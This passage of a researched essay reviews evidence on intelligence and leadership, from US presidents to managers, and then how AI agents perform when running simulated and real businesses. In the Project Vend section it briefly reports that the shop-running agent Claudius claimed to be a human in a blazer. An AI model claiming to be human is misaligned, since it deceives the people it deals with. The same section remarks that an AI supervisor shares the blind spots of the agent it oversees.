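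Simonton answers that he chose reference works that reflected scholarly consensus, and that brilliance scores are unrelated to a president's party. He adds that the adjective ratings, the biographers' questionnaires and Cox's childhood chronologies agree, although researchers collected them in different ways. Their agreement is less reassuring than it looks because all three depend on biographers. Even Cox's chronologies, which stop at age 26, draw on accounts by people who knew the child later became famous and had a reason to look for early signs of talent.

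His better evidence comes from an early version of the equation, which used a president's record of publishing books before his election in place of Intellectual Brilliance. A historian's opinion of the presidency can't change that record. It had a weight of .28, almost the same as brilliance later had, and presidents with stronger publication records also tend to have higher brilliance scores. But publishing a book also takes ambition and leisure, so it is a loose measure of intelligence.

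A related worry is that experts who like a president may rate him well on everything. In reply, Simonton cites a survey of 719 experts whose ratings of character and integrity did not match their overall rankings very closely. "Some great presidents are not great persons," he writes, giving Woodrow Wilson as an example. This shows that experts can judge a president's morals separately from his greatness, but it doesn't show that they can judge his intellect separately, which this research requires.

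It is also unclear whether "greatness" means good government. Simonton's survey of the field includes a 1976 study of 15 elected presidents, in which greatness correlated at .59 with attempts to assassinate the president, .57 with wars that Congress declared or approved, and .48 with unilateral military interventions. When 571 historians rated presidents separately for prestige, strength, activeness and accomplishments, the four ratings were nearly interchangeable. A president who kept the country out of a war would do badly on such a scale. The equation also adds to a president's predicted greatness if he was assassinated, although that is not an achievement.

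One of his own experiments strengthens this doubt. He gave students invented profiles of leaders and asked for their impressions. The students didn't know the real rankings, but their answers correlated .84 with the experts' greatness ratings and gave roughly the same weight to each fact. They seemed to infer greatness from signs of strength, activity and goodness. In a poll from 2000, 58 experts and 1,145 television viewers also weighted the six predictors in much the same way. If students and viewers reach the historians' verdicts from a handful of dramatic facts, the near-perfect agreement among historians may reflect a shared idea of what a great president looks like, and that idea could be wrong about who governed well.

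He also developed the equation from a small sample, testing about 300 possible predictors on fewer than 40 presidents. Even if those predictors had been unrelated random numbers, the best of them would typically have correlated with greatness at nearly .5. He guarded against this by requiring the equation to work on three separate surveys, and other researchers and later surveys have since broadly confirmed it. But those surveys rate almost the same presidents, and the historians mostly agree, so each new survey adds little independent evidence. An independent test needs new presidents, so it will take a long time.

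This objection is weaker against Intellectual Brilliance than against the equation, because Intellectual Brilliance was one of only 14 traits, and the strongest of 14 correlations would typically be about .33 by chance alone. Brilliance and reputation are therefore probably related, but with about 40 presidents, the true correlation could be anywhere from about .3 to .75.

### Whether a leader can be too intelligent

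If people must understand a leader in order to follow her, a very high intelligence could work against her. In 1985 Simonton turned this idea into a formula, which Antonakis and colleagues later tested. Let *z* be the leader's intelligence in standard deviations above the average of her group, and let Φ(*z*) be the share of the group who are less intelligent than she is. The theory assumes that people can follow her reasoning if they are no more than one standard deviation below her, which gives Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z* − 1) of the group. It also assumes that the people above her, 1 − Φ(*z*), will criticise her and compete for her position. Her influence is the first share minus the second:

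2Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z* − 1) − 1.

This is largest when *z* = ½ + ln 2, about 1.2. Up to that point, a more intelligent leader gains because fewer people in the group can outshine her. Beyond it, she loses more followers who can't understand her than she gains by passing the few rivals still above her. On a test with a standard deviation of 15, the peak is about 18 points above the group's average. The researchers estimated that the managers' subordinates averaged about 106, so they expected a peak near 124.

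The researchers studied 379 middle managers, mostly from seven multinational companies, and asked 2,905 subordinates, colleagues and superiors to rate them. The companies chose the raters, so managers could not pick their friends. The managers took a supervised twelve-minute intelligence test, but because of practical problems only 171 had complete data. After allowing for personality, age, sex, company, country and year, the researchers found the expected curve for eight of the ten leadership styles that people associate with good leaders. Ratings rose steeply with intelligence, peaked at an IQ of about 120 and then fell. The researchers had predicted a peak at 124, and the difference was within sampling error.

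The falling part of the curve is based on few managers. The average and spread of the scores suggest that only about 40 of the 171 managers were above the peak, and about ten were above 130. The theory also implied that people would see very clever leaders as more passive or neglectful, but the data did not show that.

The study measured perceived leadership, and Antonakis and colleagues stress that a very intelligent manager may look ineffective to the people around her and still get better results. They also expect the peak to be higher for chief executives, whose work involves more strategy and less looking after a team. The psychologist Cecil Gibb wrote in 1969 that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand", and Simonton found that highly intelligent presidents were much less likely to win by a landslide. But he also found that presidents' rated greatness rises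 in a straight line with brilliance, even at the top.

A head of government's results are harder to separate from reputation than a company manager's are. If Neustadt was right that a president has to persuade people who could refuse him, then a president who seems remote will lose votes in the legislature that a plainer speaker would have won, and even a good policy will fail. Some of the penalty for seeming too clever is therefore a real loss of effectiveness.

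### What carries over to AI

All of this evidence comes from a limited range of human ability. The managers' test scores correspond to IQs between about 82 and 146, and the lowest estimate for any president is 108. Within that range, more intelligence generally goes with somewhat better leadership. Far above it, the benefit could continue, level off or reverse, and the human data fit each possibility equally well. Correcting for range restriction doesn't help, because it only estimates the relationship across the full range of human ability.

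An AI system's score on an intelligence test also means something different from a person's. A twelve-minute test is informative about a manager because people who solve its puzzles tend to be good at many other things, a pattern psychologists have confirmed by testing large numbers of people. That pattern may not hold for software. A language model's training text may have included the puzzles or very similar ones. The test partly measures how quickly people work, but a model can finish in seconds, so its speed is not evidence of other abilities. A model might also outscore nearly everyone on the test and then lose track of a task that a junior clerk would manage. A reported "IQ of 140" is therefore not a good reason to expect a model to lead like a person with that IQ.

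The same difficulty applies to the trait that best predicted presidents' reputations, which combines wide interests, curiosity, insight and idealism. These qualities tend to occur together in people, so a rater who sees some of them can often guess the rest. But developers can train a model to be very good at mathematics without giving it anything like these qualities. Even in people, the combination is little guarantee of good leadership, since many able leaders have managed badly for reasons no test of ability would have detected.

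The argument that people struggle to understand very intelligent leaders may apply less to an AI than to a human. In his formula, Simonton assumes that a clever leader can't simplify her message without seeming condescending to followers and unsophisticated to rivals. Antonakis and colleagues accept that if everyone took a simplified message well, influence would keep rising with intelligence, though by less and less. A language model can explain the same decision to a surgeon in one way and to a bus driver in another, without either seeing the other's version. That could make a very capable system easier to follow than a very capable person, but it would not make the system easier to check. A minister deciding whether to close a hospital might understand every sentence of a simplified explanation and still be unable to tell whether the analysis behind it was right.

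Researchers can't replay a presidency with a more intelligent president, so they have had to rely on correlations between presidents' reputations and their biographies. AI models can be tested more directly, by giving models of different sizes the same organisation to run and comparing the results.

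## Why have capable leaders often managed badly?

Many capable leaders have run their administrations poorly. Herbert Hoover grew rich managing mines, Lyndon Johnson was one of the most skilful legislators in American history, Richard Nixon planned the opening to China, and Jimmy Carter could master almost any brief. Voters removed Hoover and Carter after one term, Johnson abandoned his campaign for another term, and Nixon resigned. Clever people still seem to govern somewhat better than others on average, but the exceptions are common enough to need explaining.

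### How many failures to expect

Simonton's estimates of presidents' IQ correlated with their rated greatness at about .33. Suppose that ability and performance both follow a bell curve, and measure each in standard deviations from its average. A leader whose ability is *x* then has an expected performance of .33*x*. Actual performance scatters around that figure with a standard deviation of √(1 − .33²), or .94, because many other things affect a leader's results. The chance that she performs below the median is

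Φ(−.33*x* / .94),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve below *z*. Leaders in the top quarter for ability have an average *x* of 1.27, which gives a chance of 33%, and averaging over the whole quarter gives the same answer. So about one in three of the ablest leaders performs below the median, and about one in eight is in the bottom quarter. If ability made no difference, the figures would be one in two and one in four.

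How often highly intelligent leaders perform poorly depends on how strongly intelligence correlates with performance. With the .56 correlation that Simonton found for Intellectual Brilliance, about one in five of the top quarter performs below the median. With the .17 correlation between tested intelligence and perceived leadership, about two in five do. Among Simonton's 42 presidents, a correlation of .33 implies that experts would place three or four of the ten or eleven most intelligent in the bottom half. Many examples of gifted leaders who failed therefore wouldn't show that gifted people are unusually likely to fail.

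The number of failures therefore needs no special explanation, but factors other than intelligence also affect how leaders are rated. One is luck. Hoover took office about seven months before the stock market crash of October 1929, and no management style would have made his presidency easy. Another is error in the ratings themselves. The rest are qualities that intelligence doesn't guarantee.

### Six qualities of a president

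*The Qualities of Effective Presidents* (Greenstein, 2000) compares the eleven presidents from Franklin Roosevelt to Bill Clinton, using their unpublished papers and interviews with their associates. Greenstein, a political scientist, began the work in the last months of Nixon's presidency because he wanted to understand how the man behind the opening to China had brought disaster on himself.

Greenstein settled on six qualities. A president has to communicate with the public. He needs the organisational capacity to build a team that tells him what he would rather not hear, and to set up procedures that bring him good advice. He needs political skill to get policies past people who can block them. He also needs vision, by which Greenstein means only explicit and consistent policy aims. The fifth quality is cognitive style, which is how he processes the advice and information that reach him.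 The sixth is emotional intelligence, which is how well he manages his emotions and turns them to constructive use.

Only cognitive style is close to what an IQ test measures. Greenstein thinks Harry Truman and Ronald Reagan had cognitive limitations, yet both had major policy accomplishments. He credits Johnson, Nixon, Carter and Clinton with impressive intellects but says emotional shortcomings handicapped all four. His main advice to voters is to beware of candidates who lack emotional intelligence.

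This is a historian's judgment and would be hard to test. Greenstein already knew how all but the last of these presidencies had ended, and with six qualities to choose from, it is nearly always possible to find one that a failed president lacked. The list is more useful for working out what went wrong in a particular case.

### Hoover and the tariff

Hoover, who came before the presidents in Greenstein's study, is a clear case of administrative talent without political skill. By 30 he was running a large gold mine in China. He was a hard manager, and Bunk's *Hating on Herbert Hoover* quotes a letter in which he told his brother that "men hate me more after they work for me than before". The presidency was the first political office he ran for.

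Hoover's concrete failure was the Smoot-Hawley tariff. He wanted higher duties to protect farmers, whose prices were falling. According to *What Happened When a Non-Politician Won the White House* (Rappleye, 2016), Congress turned the effort into a scramble in which thousands of manufacturers sought favours, and Hoover did not stop it. More than 1,000 economists signed a letter urging him to veto the bill, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Herbert Hoover Signs the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act*, but he signed it on 17 June 1930. The tariff reduced trade and angered other countries, though Rappleye does not think it caused the Depression.

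Rappleye blames Hoover's aversion to politics for his difficulties as president. Henry Stimson, Hoover's secretary of state, thought that he disliked fighting and that "once he gets started to fighting, he fights foolishly". When his presidency ran into trouble, Hoover worked even harder but refused to make a public show of leadership. He had earlier succeeded mostly in jobs where he could give orders, such as managing mines, but a president can't dismiss a senator who defies him.

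Historians disagree about how badly Hoover handled Congress. Snyder, in *Hoover and the Hawley-Smoot Tariff*, accepts much of the criticism of the tariff but questions the usual portrait of Hoover's leadership. Hoover could win over legislators at least some of the time. In the summer of 1929 he persuaded a special session of Congress to create a Federal Farm Board, according to the National Archives' magazine *Prologue*. The tariff was harder because nearly every member of Congress had a local industry to protect.

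### Carter and the details

In June 1978, midway through Jimmy Carter's term, Hess (1978) asked how an intelligent, decent and hardworking president with many able advisers could produce "such an undistinguished presidency". Carter's critics had two main answers.

One reason Jimmy Carter managed badly was that he wouldn't leave details to others. He once spent an hour and a half discussing how to resurface the White House tennis court, according to Washington Monthly's *Why Carter Fails* (1978). James Fallows, Carter's former chief speechwriter, wrote in 1979 that the president checked the arithmetic in budget tables and, for his first six months, personally reviewed requests to use the court. Carter denied reviewing the requests. In a passage quoted by Zengerle, Fallows replies that he had sent Carter such requests himself, with spaces for Yes and No, and that they came back initialled "J".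 Fallows had resigned and was criticising his former employer, but he had handled these notes himself.

Hess preferred the explanation that Carter cared more about how the government made policy than about what the policy was. Carter assumed that an open and thorough procedure run by good people would produce good results. But his departments had no common aim, so each prepared its proposals in isolation, and nobody could expect a plan for welfare to fit a plan for taxes. When Carter reorganised the government, he centralised energy policy and decentralised education, which gave officials no principle for planning the next change. NZPA-Reuter's *Carter ‘was not ready for office’* quotes Fallows making a similar criticism, that Carter had positions on everything but "no large view of the relations between them".

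The two explanations are related, because a president without clear priorities has no good way to decide which details to ignore. Carter also relied on his cabinet secretaries to run policy, with no central point of coordination among his own staff. According to a later Washington Monthly article, he took two and a half years to accept that this would not work. Greenstein adds that Carter failed to build relationships with the people in Washington whose help he needed.

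The same habits served Carter well at Camp David in September 1978, when he spent 13 days mediating between Egypt and Israel. Greenstein credits Carter's engineering approach of breaking problems into parts. There he could give nearly all his attention to a single problem, which a president can rarely do.

### Johnson, Nixon and unwelcome advice

Johnson had the political skill that Hoover and Carter lacked. After John F. Kennedy's assassination in November 1963, he kept Congress in session until Christmas to win one of his first legislative battles. He studied people closely and told his staff to do the same: "Watch their eyes, watch their hands" (Sidey, *When Ike Wore His Brown Suit*).

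Johnson handled advice on Vietnam badly. In 1965 he committed American troops without carefully examining how many the war would need or how long they would stay, and three years later half a million were there. Chester Cooper, who worked on his National Security Council, used to imagine telling Johnson at a meeting that he most definitely did not agree. But when Johnson asked him, Cooper heard himself answer, "Yes, Mr. President, I agree." Johnson could read people very well, but they were too afraid of him to give him their honest opinions.

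Greenstein contrasts this with how Dwight Eisenhower organised his advice. Each week, planners from the departments represented on the National Security Council wrote papers setting out the options. Where departments disagreed, the planners recorded the disagreement in the papers and the full council debated it in front of the president. Eisenhower wanted his advisers in the room together because he thought a president who saw them singly would be swayed by the last one he heard. This procedure doesn't depend on the president being good at detecting flattery, since an adviser who keeps quiet will hear a rival make the opposite case.

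Nixon also disliked face-to-face disagreement. Greenstein rates his strategic intelligence highly. Two years before taking office, Nixon made it his goal to move the United States beyond its military involvement in Vietnam, reach a balance of power with the Soviet Union and open relations with China. Greenstein thinks he had done all three by the end of his first term. But Greenstein considers him the most emotionally impaired of the eleven presidents, with extreme anger and suspicion.

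In June 1972 men working for Nixon's re-election campaign broke into the Democratic Party's headquarters in the Watergate building. Within a week Nixon approved a plan to have the Central Intelligence Agency obstruct the FBI's investigation. He was intelligent, but he used his intelligence to conceal the crime, and many of his aides later went to prison for what they did in his service. This was a failure of management as well as character, because a president whose staff could safely tell him to stop might have kept his office.

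### Did brilliant advisers cause the failure in Vietnam?

Many of the men who advised Kennedy and Johnson on Vietnam had outstanding records. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had been president of the Ford Motor Company, and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, had been a dean at Harvard. The journalist David Halberstam ironically titled his 1972 book about them "The Best and the Brightest". On one reading of the war, their brilliance contributed to the failure because they trusted their own analysis too much and their credentials discouraged others from challenging it.

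Others reply that less intelligent advisers would hardly have kept the country out of the war, and that the fighting continued for years under Nixon after these men had left. But Nixon's presidency doesn't show what less brilliant people would have done, because he inherited a war with half a million American soldiers already in it, and his chief adviser, Henry Kissinger, was a Harvard professor.

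Eisenhower's decision in 1954 is a better comparison. Vietnamese communist forces had surrounded a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, and some officials wanted the United States to intervene. Eisenhower raised the question of troop numbers at the start of the discussion, remarking that the jungles of Indochina would "absorb our divisions by the dozens", and he stayed out. Johnson also had able advisers, but he never examined that question properly. The situations differed, however, because by 1965 the United States had spent a decade supporting a government in South Vietnam.

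Johnson also had a clever adviser, Under Secretary of State George Ball, who argued against the escalation in 1965. Having brilliant advisers was not enough to prevent the war, though the evidence doesn't show that their brilliance caused it. The advisers' value depended on whether the president made them argue the case in front of him.

### Intelligence under stress

Historians can't test whether calmer people would have made Johnson's decision differently, but psychologists have studied how stress changes the way leaders use their intelligence. *Leadership Experience and Organizational Performance* (Fiedler, 1997) summarised 20 years of research on more than 1,100 leaders, many of them army officers and fire department officers. Under low stress, more intelligent leaders performed better and experience did not help. Under high stress, experienced leaders performed better, and intelligence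 tended to correlate negatively with performance. In one study of infantry officers and sergeants, among those who reported high stress with their boss, the less intelligent leaders outperformed the more intelligent ones.

Fiedler's explanation is that people rely on whatever they do well. An intelligent leader facing an emergency wants to think through the alternatives, and the delay does harm when the situation needs a quick, practised response. An experienced leader facing a question that needs careful thought is impatient to act because she believes she already knows the answer. The theory fits Hoover, who responded to political trouble by spending more hours at his desk.

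Most of this evidence is correlational. The performance scores often came from the leader's superior, and a superior who resents clever subordinates might both put them under stress and rate them badly. In a more convincing field experiment, researchers gave officer candidates in the National Guard three two-hour sessions on muscle relaxation, breathing and ways of rethinking a stressful situation. Intelligence then predicted performance better in the trained group than in a comparison group, as we would expect if stress had been keeping candidates from using their intelligence.

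In another experiment, groups of students ranked 15 objects by how useful they would be for surviving in a desert after a plane crash. Some leaders received relevant training beforehand. Their knowledge improved the group's ranking only if the researchers had told them to be directive. When the other members had the training instead, it helped only if the leader refrained from directing them. A capable leader therefore has to judge whether to instruct people or listen to them.

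### How people come to be in charge

Some bad management results from how organisations choose leaders. In 1969 Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull proposed, half in jest, that employees rise until they reach a job they can't do. The Peter Principle has come to mean that organisations promote people for excelling at their current job and neglect whether they would be good at the next one.

Benson, Li and Shue (2019), in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, studied 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms, 1,553 of whom became managers between 2005 and 2011. They measured a manager's quality by how much she improved her subordinates' sales. Better sellers were more likely to be promoted, but on average they made worse managers. NBER's *The Peter Principle Isn't Just Real, It's Costly* (2018) reports results from an earlier version of the study, which covered 214 firms. Doubling a worker's sales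 was associated with a 14.3% higher chance of promotion, relative to the usual rate, and a 7.5% fall in the sales of the people she later managed.

This could result from how firms choose whom to promote, even if being good at selling doesn't make someone a bad manager. Suppose a firm scores workers out of ten for sales and for management promise, and promotes anyone whose total is at least eleven. A worker with nine for sales needs only two for promise, while a worker with four needs seven. Among those promoted, weaker sellers will therefore tend to be better managers, even if the two abilities are unrelated among workers in general.

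To test whether firms set a lower standard for star sellers, Benson and colleagues looked at borderline cases, workers who were promoted only because their firm was promoting many people that month. Even among these workers, the stronger sellers made worse managers. The researchers estimated that promoting on expected management quality alone would have made the average new manager 30% better. Firms may still be acting sensibly, because the prospect of promotion keeps the whole sales force working hard.

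Political parties face a similar choice, since they want candidates who win elections. Greenstein notes that Carter campaigned skilfully for the presidency but showed much less of that skill in office. The skills needed to win the job and to do it probably overlap more in politics than in sales, because a president still needs to be persuasive once elected.

### What happens when chance picks the manager

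Because organisations choose their managers, studies of existing managers can't easily separate the effects of ability from those of selection. *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem with a laboratory experiment on 555 people, two-thirds of them graduate students. Each manager led four different teams of two randomly assigned workers. In half the sessions a lottery picked the managers, and in the other half the job went to those who most wanted it.

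Teams had eight minutes to solve numerical, spatial and analytical problems, and their score was their lowest score on the three types. The manager decided who worked on what and could see the team's score, but had to ask the workers which type was holding it back. The researchers then fitted the equation

*G* = *aM* + *bW* + *e*,

where *G* is the team's score, *M* is how well the manager solves such problems alone, *W* is the same for the workers, *a* and *b* are weights estimated from the data, and *e* is what remains. A manager whose teams keep producing a positive *e* is getting more out of people than their skills would predict. Having a manager one standard deviation better in this respect raised a team's score by .22 standard deviations.

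Among the 90 managers picked by lottery, this measure of management correlated at .22 with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and at .23 with skill at economic decisions, tested with a game about allocating resources. Age, sex, work experience and the ability to read emotions from photographs of eyes predicted little or nothing. The correlation with intelligence is almost the same as the .21 that Judge and colleagues found before correcting for range restriction, though with 90 managers the true value could be anywhere from about zero to .4.

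This is the best evidence that ability itself helps people manage, because the lottery rules out selection. But ability plays a small part, since a correlation of .22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation. The finding on reading emotions may not extend to government, because strangers who work together for 15 minutes have little time to form alliances or resent each other.

Managers who had asked for the job did slightly worse (.13 standard deviations) than those picked by lottery. The estimate is imprecise (*p* = .09) and shrinks a little when the researchers allow for other differences, but the volunteers are unlikely to have been better. The volunteers were also more overconfident about their performance. Among them, those who rated their own people skills highest tended to score worse on the test of reading emotions and to manage worse. Nearly all heads of government volunteered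 for the job, so overconfidence may be more common among them than among people in general.

The researchers also found that good managers monitored their teams more reliably. Managers one standard deviation above average made about half as many monitoring errors as the others, such as neglecting a type of problem on which the team was behind. In a separate study of grocery stores in South America, skill at economic decisions again predicted which managers did well, and managers with more of this skill kept products in stock more reliably. *How do you identify a good manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2026), the version in press at *The Quarterly Journal of Economics*, reports the same main results.

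### Which causes would apply to an AI

The table lists six causes of failure from these cases and experiments, with a judgment about whether each would affect an AI executive. The judgments are based on how language models and AI agents work, and tests of AI managers could overturn them.

| Cause of failure | In human leaders | Would it apply to an AI? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overload | Carter took thick briefing books away for the weekend and checked budget arithmetic | Partly | Software does not tire and can run in many copies. But each copy can take in only so much text at once, and something has to reconcile their decisions. Officials who check its work can still be overloaded. |
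| Refusal to delegate | Carter reviewed small requests himself | Less likely, and for different reasons | An AI has no habit of personal perfectionism left over from running a small business. It might still do a task itself because explaining it takes longer, and if it delegates to copies of itself, they may repeat its mistakes. |
| Poor reading of people | Hoover misjudged how to deal with Congress; overconfident volunteers misread emotions | Yes, in part | A model can learn a great deal about people from text, but it misses whatever nobody records, such as a legislator's hesitation in a corridor. |
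| Isolation from bad news | Cooper agreed with Johnson when he meant to object | Yes | Officials would still have reasons to hide their failures from whoever can punish them. An AI that depends on their reports would not see what they leave out, though it could compare more reports than a person could. |
| Lack of allies | Hoover and Carter had too few people in Washington willing to help them | Yes, probably more than for a person | An AI has no party career, old friendships or personal reputation to offer in a bargain. Its allies would mostly be allies of the people who installed it. |
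| Overconfidence | Volunteers overrated their own management | Yes | A model learns from confident human writing, and people who rate its answers may prefer a confident tone. Researchers can measure the problem by comparing its stated probabilities with what happens, which few politicians allow. |

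## How well do AI agents run organisations in tests?

No researcher appears to have put an AI agent in charge of a real government department, but several teams have given agents companies to run. Running a company is the closest tested case because a chief executive, like a minister, sets priorities, spends a limited budget and may wait weeks to learn whether a decision worked. The agents lost money in most of these tests, and only the best models of 2026 regularly made a profit.

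### How early decisions catch up with an agent

In June 2026 a Princeton team released *CEO-BENCH*, a simulated start-up, and later revised the results (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026). The test puts each agent in charge of NovaMind, a fictional firm that sells software by subscription. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and its score is the cash it holds after 500 simulated days. It can search the company's database and has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertisements, funding research and negotiating with large clients. If cash falls below zero, the firm goes bankrupt and the run ends.

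The agent can't see directly what customers want. Each simulated customer requires a certain quality at a given price, and the simulator updates her satisfaction daily:

*S*(today) = *λS*(yesterday) + (1 − *λ*)(*Q* − *R*),

where *Q* is the quality she experiences, *R* is the quality she requires, and *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly her opinion changes. If *λ* were 0.9, a fall in quality would take about a week to have half its effect. Unhappy customers damage the firm's reputation, which reduces the number of new ones. Customers decide whether to cancel only when their next monthly bill comes. Meanwhile competitors keep raising the quality that people expect. An agent that neglects the product can therefore have healthy accounts for weeks before the money stops.

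This happened in the best run by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. It recruited customers quickly and built up cash. On day 231 it wrote a program to check which customers were staying. Of about 16,000 whose bills had recently come due, some 13,700 had cancelled, including all 10,613 in one group on one of the firm's plans. Apart from some random cancellations, customers in the simulator leave only when no plan is good enough for its price, so the product must have fallen well short of what that group required. Opus 4.8 had spent about half its development money on general improvements, which competitors in the simulator copy faster than improvements aimed at particular customers. Chen and colleagues also observe that it became more passive once it had cash reserves. It eventually lost every customer but finished with $2.4 million.

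Only three of the 16 models finished any run with more money than they started with. Claude Fable 5 did best: its cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 while it paid for growth, then rose to $12.6 million, and it still had customers at the end. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. Four models went bankrupt in all three runs. Chen and colleagues rank the models by their best run, which makes them look more dependable than they are. This matters for government because a country would get only one run.

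### Competing with a fixed set of rules

Every model in the Princeton test finished behind a simple program that used no language model and ended with $15.8 million. The program kept its prices fixed, advertised to one of the 26 customer groups, and adjusted its computing capacity to recent use.

That comparison is unfair to the models. The researchers tried 24 versions of the program on the same sequence of random events that the models later faced, and kept the best. The program also looked up which advertising channel worked best for its customers, which the agents had to work out from sales data.

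The models' figures also changed considerably between versions of the results. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes an earlier version, in which Fable 5 ended with $47.2 million, Opus 4.8 with $27.8 million and GPT-5.5 with $21.3 million, all ahead of the rules. In the later version, GPT-5.5's best run ended with $33,000, while the figure for the rules was unchanged. It is unclear why the models' results fell so far. In both versions, however, most models lost money.

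*CEO ARENA* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), a test from September 2026, gives a better comparison with fixed rules. The researchers chose the rules in 75 separate simulations before testing any model against them. They then ran 27 markets, in each of which eight companies started with $500,000 each and competed for the same customers for 500 days. In three markets a different model ran each company, and in the other 24 the rules replaced one of the models. A company's score is its final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus what the company was worth at the start.

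| Chief executive | Average score | Bankruptcies in 24 runs | Effect on the seven rivals' combined score, compared with the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $117,000 | 0 | +$350,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $98,000 | 0 | −$221,000 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | $8,000 | 0 | +$134,000 |
| Fixed rules | −$47,000 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$115,000 | 1 | −$98,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$120,000 | 0 | +$109,000 |
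| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$159,000 | 3 | −$518,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,000 | 3 | −$131,000 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$435,000 | 9 | −$180,000 |

The rules came fourth and never went bankrupt, though they lost a little money on average. Two models clearly beat them. Qwen's small average profit is less certain, because it became a loss in some of the repeated runs. Of the 216 company results, 145 were losses.

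The last column is the most relevant to government. Yan and colleagues measured how a company's rivals fared when a model replaced the rules at that company and everything else started the same. Sol earned its own company $132,000 more than the rules did, but its rivals lost $221,000 between them, leaving the market as a whole about $90,000 worse off. With Astra in charge, both its own company and its rivals did better. From the accounts, the researchers hypothesise that Sol took more customers from its rivals, while companies competing with Astra cut their spending by more than they lost in sales. The estimates are rough because they come from three sequences of random events. A health minister could similarly meet her own target by moving elderly patients out of hospital and into the care of local councils, and she would appear to have managed well if her department were assessed alone.

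### Do more capable models manage better?

Intelligence test scores only weakly predict how well people manage. With AI models, researchers can compare how a small and a large model from the same family do the same job. In March 2026, *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues) made this comparison as part of a test of 11 models. Each model acted as finance chief of a consumer lender for 132 simulated months, starting with $15 million in cash. Each month it could close the books to get accurate accounts, ask investors or lenders for money, or do nothing. Money arrived one to six months after a successful request, so an agent that waited until cash was short had usually left it too late. Most failures came around months 40 to 60, when the economy turned down.

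Han and colleagues report that 16% of the model runs survived all 132 months. That figure seems to exclude Gemini 3.1 Pro, which survived half of its runs. The average survival rate across all 11 models is 19%. Two experienced finance professionals played the same simulation. Both survived, and they scored $152 million on average, nearly twice the best model's $79 million. They closed the books in 94% of months and raised a lot of money in the first 20 months, well before the downturn.

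The human result may overstate how well people perform. Two experts with the same lengths of experience as the human participants, over 8 and over 14 years, also checked the simulator's output. If they were the same two people and did the checking first, they may have known when the downturn would come, because the simulated economy follows the same course in every run.

The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, was one of the smallest, with nine billion parameters. It survived four of its five runs, while Qwen3.5-397B, more than forty times larger, survived one of five. The small model closed the books in 28% of months, while the large one ran one forecast after another but never closed them. In the run that Han and colleagues describe in detail, the large model made an optimistic plan in the first month without checking the company's records, then put off raising money until the cash was nearly gone.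 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 examined the company once at the start, then took no action in 99% of months until the company ran out of cash.

Analysis therefore helps an organisation little unless the manager checks the facts regularly and acts in time. In Weidmann and colleagues' study, the better human managers also monitored more reliably. It is less clear that the smaller Qwen is the better manager, because if two equally good models had five runs each and half of the ten survived, a split at least as uneven as four to one would occur by chance about one time in five.

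In the other tests, more capable models usually did better. Opus 4.8 did much better at NovaMind than Opus 4.7, which responded to trouble by cutting spending and waiting. OpenAI's two models took the top two places in CEO Arena, but DeepSeek's Flash model again finished slightly ahead of the Pro version. Ability seems to matter when the gap between models is wide. A government choosing between two good models would learn more from testing them on the actual job than from comparing their size or general test scores.

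### Choosing between advisers who disagree

The finance chief in that simulation has no colleagues to argue with, whereas a prime minister spends much of her time deciding between ministers who disagree. A second benchmark from June 2026, also called CEO-Bench but unrelated to the Princeton one, tests this kind of decision. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) contains 13 scenarios in which a chief executive must move money between parts of a company. The heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing want different things, and each has information that the others lack. For example, the finance chief may know that borrowing is about to get harder, while the marketing chief knows that demand for a new product won't last. The model must decide how much money to move and where, and explain how it weighed the advice.

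A scoring program marked the plans out of 100. Overall scores ranged from 64 for Nemotron-9B to 74 for Gemma-4-27B. All five models did best at obeying formal limits, such as a cap on how much a unit may receive, scoring between 79 and 93. They did worst at judging how large a change the situation called for, with scores between 58 and 70. Dai and colleagues found that models sometimes adopted a single adviser's view, made a small, safe change when the case was unclear, or ignored the company's earlier decisions.

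These results are weak evidence about current AI. The models were small or already old, and each attempted each scenario only once. A single model considered all four advisers' views and made the decision in one pass, so no adviser could argue back. The scores also depend on the researchers' idea of a reasonable plan. Qwen-Plus scored 87 on the scenarios meant to be hardest and 60 on the easy ones, which suggests that the scoring or the labels are unreliable. Dai and colleagues report that models which engaged more with conflicting advice tended to act less decisively. In the averages, though, the two models that combined the advice best also scored highest for boldness.

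### Shops with real customers

Real customers look for ways around rules that simulated customers follow. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a fridge, baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, managed the stock and set the prices. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius lost money, claimed at one point to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss.

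The second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and better tools. By December 2025 the business had expanded to New York and London and rarely ended a week at a loss. One of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that required the agent to look up a product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price. The prices and delivery times it quoted went up but became realistic. This is encouraging for government work, much of which already runs on procedures of this kind.

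Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager, Seymour Cash, to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. The two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic concluded that the manager may have hurt the business, and noted that both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots. A government that planned to have one AI system supervise another would face the same problem unless the two differed enough to make different mistakes.

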